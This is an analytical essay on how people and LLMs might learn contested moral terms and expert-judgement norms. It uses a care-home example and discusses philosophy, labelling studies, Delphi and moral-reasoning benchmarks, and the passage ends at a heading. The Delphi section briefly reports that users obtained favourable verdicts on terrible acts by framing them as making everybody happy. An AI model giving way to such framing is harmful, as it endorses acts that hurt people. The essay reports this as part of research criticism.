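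According to Gallie, people use an essentially contested concept to credit somebody with a valuable achievement. The achievement has several parts, which people can weigh differently, and new circumstances can change what counts as achieving it. Each side also knows that others dispute its use of the term. Gallie added two conditions to exclude disputes that come only from confusion over a word. First, all sides must take their use of the term from a shared model, as carers might from a nurse whom they all remember as having done the job well. Second, the competition between them must plausibly help to sustain that achievement.

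Dignity in care seems to meet most of these conditions, though it is unclear whether arguing about the word "sweetheart" improves the care. "Harassment" fits less well because it names a wrong. But competent people can disagree about whether a term applies even if it doesn't meet all of Gallie's conditions.

### Contest, vagueness and ignorance

Colleagues can also disagree about a norm for reasons other than a dispute over its terms, and the newcomer should respond to each differently. If some of them don't know that the resident asked to be called "sweetheart", somebody should tell them. If a term in the norm is vague and this is a borderline case, they could draw the line arbitrarily and lose little. Neither remedy works in a real dispute over a term, because both sides know the facts, have reasons for their views, and would reject an arbitrary choice.

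A single round of questions can't distinguish vagueness from disagreement. Suppose that in one home every colleague finds "sweetheart" borderline, and on any given day has a 70% chance of calling it acceptable. In another home, 70% of colleagues always call it acceptable and 30% never do. Asking everyone once would produce about the same 70/30 split in both homes. Asking again a month later would reveal the difference, because colleagues in the first home would repeat their answers only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while those in the second would always repeat them.

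Consistency doesn't rule out ignorance, since people can be consistently misinformed. We can check for this by supplying the missing facts. If a colleague objects to calling a resident "sweetheart" but withdraws her objection on learning that the resident asked for it, she only lacked information. Another colleague might reply that the resident asked for it because she had given up hope of anyone using her surname. That colleague has a view about what dignity requires, and more facts about the request may not change it.

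### McDowell's outsider

A well-known argument by the philosopher John McDowell suggests that even an undisputed thick term may be out of reach for some learners. His 1981 paper was aimed at *non-cognitivism*, roughly the view that moral judgements express attitudes and do not describe facts. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs it with four premises, which in plainer words are:

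1. There are some moral terms that people can genuinely apply, correctly or incorrectly. Calling an act cruel is more than letting off steam.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, people who genuinely apply a term are responding to a natural kind of thing, one that exists whatever anybody values.
3. If a term picks out such a kind, an outsider could in principle master which acts it covers, without trying to understand why the community cares about them.
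4. For at least one of these terms, such an outsider could not do so even in principle.

Premises 3 and 4 imply that at least one of these terms does not pick out a natural kind. If non-cognitivism were true, nobody could genuinely apply that term (premise 2). But people can (premise 1), so non-cognitivism is false.

Premise 4 is the one that matters for learning. McDowell supports it with a thought experiment about an observer who neither shares a moral community's admiration for acts that show some virtue nor tries to make sense of it. He doubts that this observer could always predict which new acts the community will count as showing that virtue. A care home, for example, might call it degrading to talk over a resident's head, cut up food that she can cut herself, laugh when she falls, or clap when she finishes her lunch. Described in neutral terms, these acts have very little in common.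 To someone who shares the staff's concerns, they all treat an adult as less than an adult. Philosophers call a term *shapeless* if the acts it covers have no such unity under neutral descriptions.

R. M. Hare, one of McDowell's targets, thought premise 4 plainly false. He imagined a hard-bitten person who does not admire kindness but can recognise the qualities that other people call kind. He thought this person could easily predict that those people would also apply the word to someone with slightly different qualities. Blomberg points out that this begs the question, because Hare assumes that "kind" already has a separate descriptive sense. But Blomberg still finds McDowell's argument weak, because later non-cognitivists such as Allan Gibbard and Simon Blackburn can reject premise 2, and because premise 4 rests on a contestable intuition about the thought experiment. The second criticism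 seems right, since few of us have reliable intuitions about what an observer could find in a million examples.

The argument also has less bearing on LLMs than it may appear to. McDowell's outsider makes no attempt to understand the community's outlook, while an LLM learns from text in which people complain of being degraded, explain why, and apologise. It can learn a great deal about their concerns from this text without sharing them. McDowell also imagines a "reasonably cohesive" community, whose members mostly agree about what the term covers. He considers whether an outsider could learn that agreed use, so his argument does not address a home where the staff are split over "sweetheart".

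### Learning a term without a pattern

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) begins with how descriptive information changes our verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise, and think she did wrong. We learn that she had to break it to save a life, and decide she did right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first view.

One argument against shapelessness is based on how people learn moral terms. Everybody learns them from a finite number of examples and then applies them to new cases. If the examples had nothing in common that a learner could pick up, they would be no guide to new cases, and nobody could master the term. The acts a moral term covers must therefore share some descriptive pattern, though it may be too complicated for anyone to state.

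*Moral particularists* reject the view that morality is best understood in terms of principles. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts, 2011) argues that this dispute extends to thick concepts, because anyone who thinks these concepts cannot be reduced to separate components must also accept shapelessness and particularism.

A calculation partly supports Jackson, Pettit and Smith. Suppose two newcomers have learned "degrading" from different examples, and the word has no pattern that either can use. On new cases both guess at random between yes and no, so they agree about half the time. The chance that they agree on at least 18 of 20 cases is about 1 in 5,000. If newcomers regularly agree that often, they must have learned something in common.

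Particularists can accept this and still deny that the newcomers picked up a descriptive pattern. Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, argues that we can learn moral concepts from instances that need not be alike in ways that only a believer in principles could accept. The newcomers may agree, for example, because both see that clapping when an adult finishes lunch treats them like a child, which is an evaluative similarity. Their agreement would then come from a shared outlook, just as people's agreement about "disturb" may come from a shared inductive bias.

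But something has to set off that outlook, and a newcomer has only ordinary sights and sounds to go on. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts *supervenience*, the principle that there can be no moral difference without some non-moral difference. Some function must therefore lead from the ordinary facts to the verdicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), both sides agree that this function need not amount to a moral principle, since it may be a huge list of alternatives that includes irrelevant details and explains nothing. Particularism about principles is therefore compatible with supervenience, but a learner, human or not, could not memorise such a list. Whatever people learn must be compact enough for a human brain, even if it is compact only for brains that respond to things as ours do.

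Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that shapelessness conflicts with the platitude that terms apply to things because of how those things are. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) defends shapelessness against this charge, but describes the defence as limited.

The best-known argument for particularism is from *holism*, the view that the same consideration can count in favour of an act in one context and against it in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a funny remark. That a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it, a reason to keep quiet, or no reason at all. Holism does rule out one simple way of learning. Suppose staff can use a nickname or a surname, and the resident may or may not have asked for the nickname:

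| | She asked for the nickname | She did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use the nickname | respectful | degrading |
| Staff use her surname | degrading | respectful |

No system that adds up fixed weights can reproduce this table. Suppose an act starts with a score of *c*, using the nickname adds *a*, her having asked for it adds *b*, and a positive total means "degrading". The two degrading cases score *a* + *c* and *b* + *c*, so their sum, *a* + *b* + 2*c*, must be positive. The two respectful cases score *a* + *b* + *c* and *c*, which add up to the same sum, but here it must not be positive. A learner that can consider combinations of features could learn the table from one example of each of the four cases. So holism makes learning hard only if a great many features interact in irregular ways, and neural networks are quite good at learning interactions.

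If an LLM judged hundreds of new cases of degrading treatment just as the members of a close-knit home did, that would be good evidence that a finite learner can find a pattern in their verdicts. It would not refute premise 4, because the LLM would have learned from text full of evaluation and might have found a pattern in how people respond. A proper test would use a learner trained only on neutral descriptions labelled with the home's verdicts. Even then, failure might only mean that the learner needed more examples, and success would not show whether it could explain why an act was degrading or recognise new ways of degrading people.

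### Asking about features and asking about the rule

Companies that want to detect violations automatically can train a model to recognise the features a rule mentions and then apply the rule mechanically. If a code of conduct bans dehumanising speech, for example, any comment the model labels as dehumanising counts as a violation. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this method reproduces people's own verdicts in *Judging facts, judging norms*.

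They made up four rules: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a code for dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high skin exposure or a high sugar content. For each rule they collected 2,000 images or short texts, and 20 online workers labelled every item in each of two conditions. In the *descriptive* condition, workers only said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a worker's labels as a judgment that the item broke the rule if the worker ticked any of the three features. In the *normative* condition, workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

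Workers who saw the rule found fewer violations in all four settings, although the two methods should logically give the same verdicts. The share of workers whose answers implied a violation differed between conditions by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothes and comments, and about 20 for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals. Among meals where workers disagreed on the descriptive labels, it was significant for 63%.

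The counting method could in theory have caused some of this gap. A worker who wrongly ticks each of three absent features 10% of the time will seem to find a violation in 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of innocent items. But when the researchers compared the features one at a time, normative workers still reported 11 of the 12 less often. In a check on part of the data, asking about the features before the verdict did not significantly change the verdicts. Workers who knew that the clothes were for an office or school, but had not seen the rule, still gave significantly different labels from those who had seen it.

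Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when judging violations, because a false accusation harms someone in a way that mislabelling a skirt as short does not. If a false accusation is *c* times as bad as a missed violation, a judge should accuse only if she thinks the probability of a violation is above *c*/(1 + *c*). Suppose she is 60% sure that a skirt counts as short. If wrongly calling it short is as bad as wrongly calling it not short, she will call it short. But if a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, her threshold is 75%, and she will say that nobody broke the rule. This explanation fits the study's results, but the study did not test it directly.

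The difference also affected models trained on the labels. Those trained on descriptive labels were worse at predicting whether people would see a violation, and more often predicted one where people saw none. Accuracy fell about as much as it would from adding random errors to 20–40% of the labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For the forum comments, switching to normative labels raised a small model's accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model trained on descriptive labels raised it by only 2.1%. These models were much weaker than current LLMs, and all the workers came from one platform, so the exact figures may not generalize. But a better model would not fix the underlying problem, because it would learn the wrong labels more accurately.

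If the care home recorded pet names and raised voices and inferred violations of dignity from the record, it would probably also accuse more people than the staff would. This does not prove that the staff are right. When they give colleagues the benefit of the doubt, they may do so at the residents' expense. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should settle the facts first or start from a verdict.

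### The case of Delphi

In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a language model trained on about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, many of them from crowd workers. Users typed in a situation and received a short verdict, such as "it's rude". In tests, human evaluators approved of about 92% of its answers. But visitors to the public website soon found that they could get favourable verdicts on terrible acts by adding that the acts would make everybody happy.

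A model can get a high overall score while doing badly on disputed terms. If 90% of the test situations are clear and 10% are disputed, a model that gets all of the clear ones and a fifth of the disputed ones right scores 92%.

In a 2022 audit of Delphi, Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected to automating moral judgements at all, as well as to Delphi's errors. Delphi had learned what certain people tended to say about situations, and it presented its predictions as moral verdicts. Talat and colleagues wanted researchers to concentrate on actual uses of the technology and to make systems transparent, democratic and easy to hold to account.

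The journal version of the Delphi research, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, describes the system more modestly, as trained to predict the moral judgements of participants in the United States. It also reports that the system has limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. The narrower description meets part of the criticism, because a data set of Americans' judgements can support predictions about Americans. But the output "it's rude" still reads as a verdict, whereas "Most of the Americans we asked would call this rude" would show users that it is a prediction of people's opinions and prompt them to ask how many disagreed.

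### Majority, spread or authority

Anyone who trains a model on a disputed term has to decide whose verdicts the model should match. The usual choice is the *majority verdict*, which gives every case a single label but depends heavily on who answers. Suppose 14 staff and 6 residents judge whether it is degrading for staff to call residents "sweetheart". If every resident says yes and every staff member says no, the majority finds it acceptable by 70% to 30%, despite the unanimous objection of the people being addressed. With ten of each, the vote would be tied.

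Majorities are also unreliable when few people answer. Balagopalan and colleagues found that many popular data sets have only a handful of labels per item. If 60% of a community finds an act acceptable and a researcher asks three people at random, at least two of them will call it unacceptable about 35% of the time.

A model could instead learn to predict the spread of verdicts, for example that 70% of raters find "sweetheart" acceptable and 30% do not. This keeps information that a majority label discards, especially if the data also show who disagreed. It takes more raters, since with only 20 a true figure of 70% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The larger problem is that a care worker still has to choose what to call the resident. She can use the spread to choose if she also knows how much the word would hurt or please different residents. If a resident who finds it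 degrading is hurt three times as much as one who likes it is pleased, the expected harm is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and the expected benefit is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so she should avoid the word even though most people approve of it. But setting that weight at three means taking a position on how much dignity matters.

The remaining option is to match the *verdict of a recognised authority*, such as the manager of the home. The main advantage is that other people act on her decisions. Her rulings are also likely to be more consistent than a crowd's, and they show what she will enforce. However, an authority may be mistaken or self-serving. Balagopalan and colleagues describe a related distinction, drawn by Röttger and colleagues, between collecting labellers' varied beliefs and giving them detailed guidelines so that they all apply the same one. Guidelines produce cleaner labels, but somebody has to write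 them, and people then dispute who that should be.

### Institutions that settle classifications

Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast built a theory of social order around this advantage in 2012. They asked how a community without a central police force gets ordinary people to punish violations, and to punish the same ones. They proposed that members coordinate on the verdicts of a classification institution.

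Suppose two colleagues both think that "sweetheart" is degrading, and hear a third use it. Whoever objects loses 2 through awkwardness. If both object, the habit stops, which is worth 5 to each of them, but one objection alone changes nothing. A colleague who thinks the other will object with probability *p* can expect 5*p* − 2 from objecting, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.4. While staff opinion is divided, each may put *p* at 0.3, and both stay silent. If the manager then rules against the word and this raises *p* to 0.9, both object, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether the word is degrading.

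Rulings have this effect only if people expect one another to follow them. Hadfield and Weingast argue that an institution therefore needs qualities including clarity, stability, generality, neutrality and impersonal reasoning. Legal philosophers such as Fuller had recommended similar qualities as part of the rule of law, but here their role is more practical. Staff who suspect the manager favours her friends cannot rely on each other to back her.

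In an interview for *Community Perspective*, published by AI2050, a research programme that funds her work, Hadfield describes early findings from the Turkana of Kenya, whose elders settle disputes. Researchers asked people whether they would help enforce a decision by the elders, for instance that a goat thief must hand over three goats. People felt less obliged to help if the elders had failed to announce the meeting in all the villages, as their rules require. A learner that knew only the elders' decision would therefore sometimes mispredict whether people would help enforce it.

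Hadfield suggests that a machine unsure about an act could consult a specialised model or "quickly pull together a little jury". A 2026 research agenda develops this idea into *model specification institutions*, which would give AI agents access to a community's rulings. Each institution would convene a citizens' assembly, an expert panel or a jury, under selection rules that AI developers do not control. It would write down the community's standards, publish examples of acts that meet them, and run a service that agents could query while they worked. Hard cases would go to human jurors, or to a model that predicts jurors' verdicts and is regularly checked against real ones.

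In one of the agenda's examples, an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer receives emails in which a salesperson disparages a racial group. Some democratic communities might want the agent to avoid that supplier, and others might think that a salesperson's opinions should not affect a purchase. The agent cannot tell from the word "respect" which sort of community it is in, but it could ask.

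This would help decide whose verdict to match, but it is still a plan and has gaps. Under the agenda, trade associations could set up such institutions and retailers could choose whether to join, so a retailer might look for one whose rulings suit it. Using a model to predict jurors' verdicts also brings back the difficulties of forecasting, at least between checks. And a ruling against "degrading nicknames" doesn't settle whether "young lady" is one.

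A ruling also does not end the dispute about dignity. After the manager has banned "sweetheart", a colleague can say without contradiction that she got it wrong, so "degrading" can't simply mean whatever the manager classifies as degrading. Hadfield says in the interview that whether something is constitutional is a matter of what the community is thinking now, not a fact in the environment. This helps in thinking about which rulings will hold. It is less convincing as an account of what judges mean, because a dissenting judge who says that the majority has misread the constitution is not reporting what the community thinks.

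### Forecasting a dispute and joining it

That colleague's complaint underlies a more general objection to all three targets. Someone who calls an act degrading criticises it and can be asked for her reasons, whereas someone who says "70% of staff would call this acceptable" makes no criticism. The forecaster has to withdraw her statement if she learns that 70% object, but the person who called the act degrading can stand by hers even if she is in the minority. According to this objection, a system that only forecasts verdicts is therefore not using the term at all, however accurate it is.

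Predicting how people will apply a term differs from arguing about how they should, and the difference matters most when the term is changing. In the mid-1970s campaigners at Cornell University helped to popularise the phrase "sexual harassment" for conduct that many employers had treated as harmless flirting. A model trained on workplace verdicts from 1970 would have predicted, probably correctly, that most managers saw nothing wrong with the conduct. The women who objected were arguing that people should judge it differently, and in time many people did. They could not have made that argument by summarising the earlier verdicts, whether as a majority, a spread or an official ruling.

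Following an instruction can also require more than predicting what the person who gave it has in mind. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished a *concept*, such as fairness, from people's various *conceptions* of it. A manager who tells her deputy to draw up a fair rota may want the deputy to work out what is fair, and may be glad to be corrected if her own first idea was unfair. In that case, a system that only predicted her first idea would have misunderstood the request.

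The objection leaves open the possibility that a machine could do more than forecast what people would say. Human newcomers forecast too. In her first week, our newcomer avoids "sweetheart" only because she is guessing what her colleagues would say, but nobody concludes that she can't use the word "degrading". She joins the dispute when she starts giving reasons that others can assess and changing her verdicts when others give better ones. Researchers could test how far an LLM's stated reasons guide its verdicts. For example, they could rebut a reason and check whether the verdict changes in that case and in similar ones, but stays the same in cases where the reason was irrelevant.

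A forecaster can also unintentionally influence a dispute. Suppose 40% of staff think "sweetheart" is degrading, and the home installs a system that always returns the majority verdict. If a tenth of the remaining objectors stop objecting each year because the system's verdicts keep going against them, only about 24% will still object after five years. The verdicts will match the views of more and more staff, partly because of the system's own influence. The home could reduce this effect by having the system report the split and each side's reasons, and leaving the verdict to people whom the residents can question.

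## Norms that rest on expert judgement

One night a resident with dementia keeps climbing out of bed and hitting anyone who comes near. Our newcomer thinks staff should restrain him before he falls. A senior nurse watches him for a minute, gives him the pain relief he missed at supper, and sits with him until he settles. Everyone on the shift agrees restraint was unnecessary. The newcomer asks the nurse how she knew, and the nurse can say only that he looked in pain.

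The restraint rule requires staff to do what a trained person would judge appropriate, and some legal norms have the same form. In 1957 a patient named John Bolam sued an English hospital after he broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy. Staff had not given him a muscle relaxant or held him down, and doctors disagreed about whether they should have. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, and the hospital won.

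Even a norm with an explicit formula may need an expert to apply it. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that people fail to take reasonable care if they omit a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability P of the accident times the loss L:

B < P × L.

Suppose an alarm mat beside the bed costs £300 a year and would prevent a fall costing £20,000. If the yearly chance of that fall is 2%, the expected loss is £400, and the home should buy the mat. If it is 1%, the expected loss is only £200. The newcomer can do this sum, but she needs someone who knows how the resident moves to tell her whether the chance is 1% or 2%.

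### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge like the nurse's *tacit*. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he gave the example of a cyclist, who stays upright by steering to the side she is starting to fall towards. For a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of her path must be inversely proportional to the square of her speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off. Polanyi also described a medical student who at first sees only a heart and ribs in a chest X-ray, but begins to see the lungs after some weeks of listening to a radiologist.

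Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart built a theory of skill around such cases in *Mind over Machine* (1986). Novices follow explicit rules, they thought, while experts recognise a situation as similar to earlier ones and respond without working anything out. Together these ideas suggest an argument against machines:

1. Experts apply norms such as "clinically necessary" by recognising situations, without following rules.
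2. They cannot fully state what they recognise.
3. People can give a machine only what they can state.
4. So no machine can apply these norms as experts do.

There is good evidence that experts often can't explain how they make their judgements, although they can often explain more than they think they can. Nurses in neonatal intensive care sometimes detect a dangerous infection before blood tests do. When researchers first asked some of these nurses how they did it, the nurses couldn't say. The researchers then took them through particular cases in detail and compiled a list of the cues they had used, including some that were missing from the medical literature.

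The third premise is false of machines that learn from examples, though it was reasonable when programmers wrote expert systems by interviewing experts and coding their answers as rules. A person now supplies cases with an expert's verdict on each, and training adjusts the numbers in a neural network until its outputs match the verdicts, so nobody has to state the pattern. In 2016 Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google trained a network on about 128,000 photographs of retinas, which 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded for diabetic eye disease. On a new set of photographs, with one setting, the network caught 97.5% of the cases that specialists thought needed referral and cleared 93.4% of the others.

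The Dreyfus brothers anticipated this reply in 1988. They accepted that neural networks avoid the need for stated rules, but argued that a network would have to be very like a human brain to generalise as people do. This is the earlier worry about shared inductive bias. The retina result counts against that worry for one narrow task, but the worry could still apply to restraint, which depends on a much wider range of facts.

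### Too few cases, and missing outcomes

A care home cannot supply 128,000 graded examples. Under the noiseless bound, a learner with 50 candidate rules needs 139 examples, which would take more than eleven years to collect in a home that makes twelve restraint decisions a year. An LLM trained on nursing textbooks starts with far better candidate rules and should need fewer examples, but textbooks contain mainly what experts have managed to put into words.

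The outcomes are also incomplete. Suppose staff restrain agitated residents in 40 of 100 incidents, and six of the other 60 incidents end in injury. Nobody knows how many of the 40 would have ended in injury without restraint. If staff had restrained no one, the injury rate across all 100 incidents could have been anything from 6%, if none of the 40 had ended in injury, to 46%, if all had. More records of the same kind will not narrow this range. To narrow it, staff would have to try something else in some of the cases where they now restrain people, which may be unethical.

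Experts also disagree. MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, learned from a trainer's judgements. The trainer rated how strongly each possible response bore on four duties, such as respect for autonomy, and then chose the right response. The program searched for a rule that explained all of the choices. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, it needed one definite answer per case, so it could not learn from two trainers who disagreed and could only approximate what one ethicist would say.

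Disagreement is common even where the question looks purely medical. Researchers often measure agreement with *kappa*, the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two nurses each call restraint necessary half the time, they would agree on 50% of cases by chance, so agreeing on 75% gives a kappa of (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.5. In the field trials for the fifth edition of the American psychiatric manual, published in 2013, pairs of clinicians separately interviewed the same patients. Their kappa for major depression was only 0.28. Some patients may have told the two clinicians different things, but a model trained on either clinician's diagnoses would have reproduced much of the disagreement.

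### When experience produces skill

When experts disagree, it matters whether any of them can be trusted. Daniel Kahneman, who had long documented errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who admired the intuitions of fire commanders, explored their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition is trustworthy if her environment contains stable connections between the cues she can perceive and what happens next, and if she has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Fire commanders and neonatal nurses often meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or forecast distant political events do not, because the cues they have predict so little. How confident an expert feels is a poor guide to whether her intuition is right.

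Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe a physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true.

The senior nurse in the care home is probably skilled at recognising pain, because she sees within an hour of giving pain relief whether the resident settles, and can learn from the result. Her judgement about when to restrain a resident is probably untested, since she never sees what he would have done without the restraint.

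A machine needs stable connections between cues and outcomes as much as a nurse does, since training can't find a pattern that isn't there. But the machine can use weaker connections. Kahneman and Klein point out that simple formulas often beat experts where cues are only slightly informative, because a formula uses the cues the same way every time. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple formula to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians and found that the formulas were, on average, more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A machine can also learn from outcomes that arrive years late, as long as somebody has recorded which case each belongs to.

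A machine could learn to match experts' verdicts even if neither condition holds, so its agreement with them is evidence of skill only to the extent that the experts themselves are skilled. For example, a network trained on stock pickers' choices might predict those choices very well and lose just as much money as the stock pickers do.

Calling restraint "necessary" also involves judging how bad an injury is compared with being restrained. If a serious injury is 20 times as bad as an hour of restraint, then an hour of restraint that would prevent the injury is worthwhile when the probability of injury is above 5%. A family that thought the injury only five times as bad would set the threshold at 20%. Good records could be used to check whether the nurse estimates the probability well, but not whether 20 is the right number.

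### Matching verdicts

Suppose a model agrees with an average nurse on 78% of restraint cases, while two nurses agree with each other on only 75%. If every case has a right answer and each nurse independently gets it with probability p, two nurses agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.75 gives p ≈ 0.85, so even a perfect judge would agree with a nurse only 85% of the time. A model that agrees 78% of the time would be right in about 90% of cases, more often than the nurses. If the nurses instead belong to two schools of thought, this calculation doesn't apply, and the model's answers may just match those of the larger school. Studies therefore need to report how often experts agree with each other, and preferably why they disagree.

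In *Judge AI*, the best-known comparison with judges, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given the same appeal to law students and to only 31 American federal judges. The case came in four versions, which varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Students showed a similar pattern, while the judges responded to sympathy.

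Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude drafted and the two researchers edited, GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

With 31 judges split about evenly between two conditions, the standard error of the difference between the two groups can be as large as 18 percentage points. The experiment could easily have missed a 30-point effect of precedent on the judges, and running GPT-4o more times would not make that effect easier to detect. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that GPT-4o ignored sympathy, but weak evidence that judges ignore precedent.

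Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge. They reason, as quoted by Norton and Rapoport (2025) in *Cyber-U*, that a model that decides like students must be worse than professional judges unless students are better judges than professionals. They regard a judge's willingness to depart from a rule that would lead to a bad result as a strength. But resembling students in one respect does not make a model as bad as students overall, and Kahneman and Klein's conditions give another reason for doubt. A judge rarely finds out whether her ruling was just. If a higher court reverses it, she learns only that other judges disagreed. Long experience on the bench could therefore teach her what her colleagues accept without making her any wiser about whom to sympathise with.

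Norton, a bankruptcy judge, describes a subtler skill. If the law compels a bad result, she will hold her nose "and do it". But she may rule from the bench instead of writing an opinion, add a footnote urging a higher court to reconsider, or warn the lawyers in advance that they should settle. An experiment that records only whether a judge upholds a conviction does not capture these choices.

Posner returned to the subject in a lecture in April 2026. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a further experiment, on which state or country's law should govern a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes of fact or law, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. It is hard to see the judges' inconsistency here as wisdom. Posner also suggested that models might be formalists because they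 learn from published opinions, which give the "official story" of a decision and may leave out what influenced the judge. If so, an LLM has read a huge number of experts' verdicts without seeing some of what the experts responded to. This is Polanyi's difficulty again, since a network can learn a pattern that nobody has stated only if its examples contain the relevant details.

### Matching reasons

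A model could reach the same verdict as an expert for bad reasons, or reason well and still disagree with the expert about a close case. MINT Research Lab, the philosopher Seth Lazar's group at Johns Hopkins University, mostly avoids scoring verdicts because reasonable people disagree about them. The lab tests whether models notice what matters in a case, connect it to reasons, use those reasons to reach a verdict, and make judgements that are consistent with one another.

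*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of experts' reasons. Philosophers wrote a scoring guide, or *rubric*, for each of 1,000 moral dilemmas, listing the points that a good analysis should cover. A separate LLM then checked models' analyses against each point. The best models covered only about 60% to 70% of the points, by weight.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. Someone who writes an analysis follows one line of argument, while someone who writes a rubric tries to list everything relevant. They asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the philosophers' rubrics these captured. The figures are percentages:

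| | Analysis of the dilemma | Rubric for the dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 85.7 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models know most of the considerations that philosophers think relevant. That seems right for the frontier models, but the bottom two rows are a reason for caution. Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing rubrics. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models have enough moral knowledge. It could also mean that the test is easy, because a long list of familiar considerations (consent, honesty, effects on third parties) will match much of any rubric. Scoring each model's rubric against the philosophers' rubric for a *different* dilemma would show how well a generic list scores.

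There is also no human score to compare with the 89%. That result would be remarkable if a second philosopher's rubric captured only 70% of the first's, but the models would still be behind if it captured 98%. To check the LLM that did the scoring, Chiu and colleagues used two experts' labels for a sample of 7,176 pairs of responses and criteria, and chose one expert at random as the ground truth. Comparing the two experts' labels with each other would have provided a human standard for judging the scoring model.

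Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the philosophers' rubrics broke MoReBench's requirement that criteria be general, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. Some of that gain may be a fair correction, but more general criteria are also easier to satisfy, so some of it may have come from making the test easier.

In his 2026 essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar says he is increasingly confident that AI systems can reason well about individual cases, but he is less satisfied with how their judgements fit together. His group wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, ranging from least to most worth choosing, and had models choose between each version and 30 other statements. A coherent judge should choose a statement more often as it improves. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, compared with 10% for a model trained only to predict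 text. Lazar also stresses that his results mostly concern knowing what one should do, which is different from doing it.

He also concedes that anyone who summarises a real situation in fewer than 500 words has already picked out most of what matters. This is very important for expert norms, because the senior nurse's skill was in seeing that the man was in pain. Both the newcomer and an LLM could reach the same verdict from a written case that mentioned his clenched jaw and the missed tablet.

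### Winning readers' approval

Several studies have asked people who are not experts to judge advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who wrote them. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations more highly than those written by undergraduates. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) made a harder comparison, between GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist" column in the *New York Times*. Lay readers rated GPT-4o's advice as more trustworthy and more correct than his.

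Lay readers might miss flaws that a specialist would see, and GPT-4o's training data might have included some of the columns. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) addressed both problems in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They used 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4's release and gave the model one of Appiah's replies so that it could match his style. They showed people both sets of advice without saying who had written them. Lay readers chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time and MBA students 51.3%. A panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics chose it 55.5% of the time.

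Only the lay readers' preference was statistically significant. Just 11 experts made these choices, and the confidence interval for their preference runs from about 34% to 75%. That range is compatible with a clear preference for either adviser, so the study cannot show that experts thought the two equally good.

The same researchers found that approval depends partly on the label. In a larger experiment, 72.6% of participants said before seeing any advice that they would rather hear from a human expert. Of those who read both pieces of advice with the authors named, 53.2% preferred Appiah's, compared with 46.3% of those who read the same advice unlabelled. People who like a piece of advice may not know whether it is good, just as a patient who likes a doctor's manner may not know whether the treatment was necessary. Nobody in these studies followed the advice and reported what happened.

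### Asking the right person

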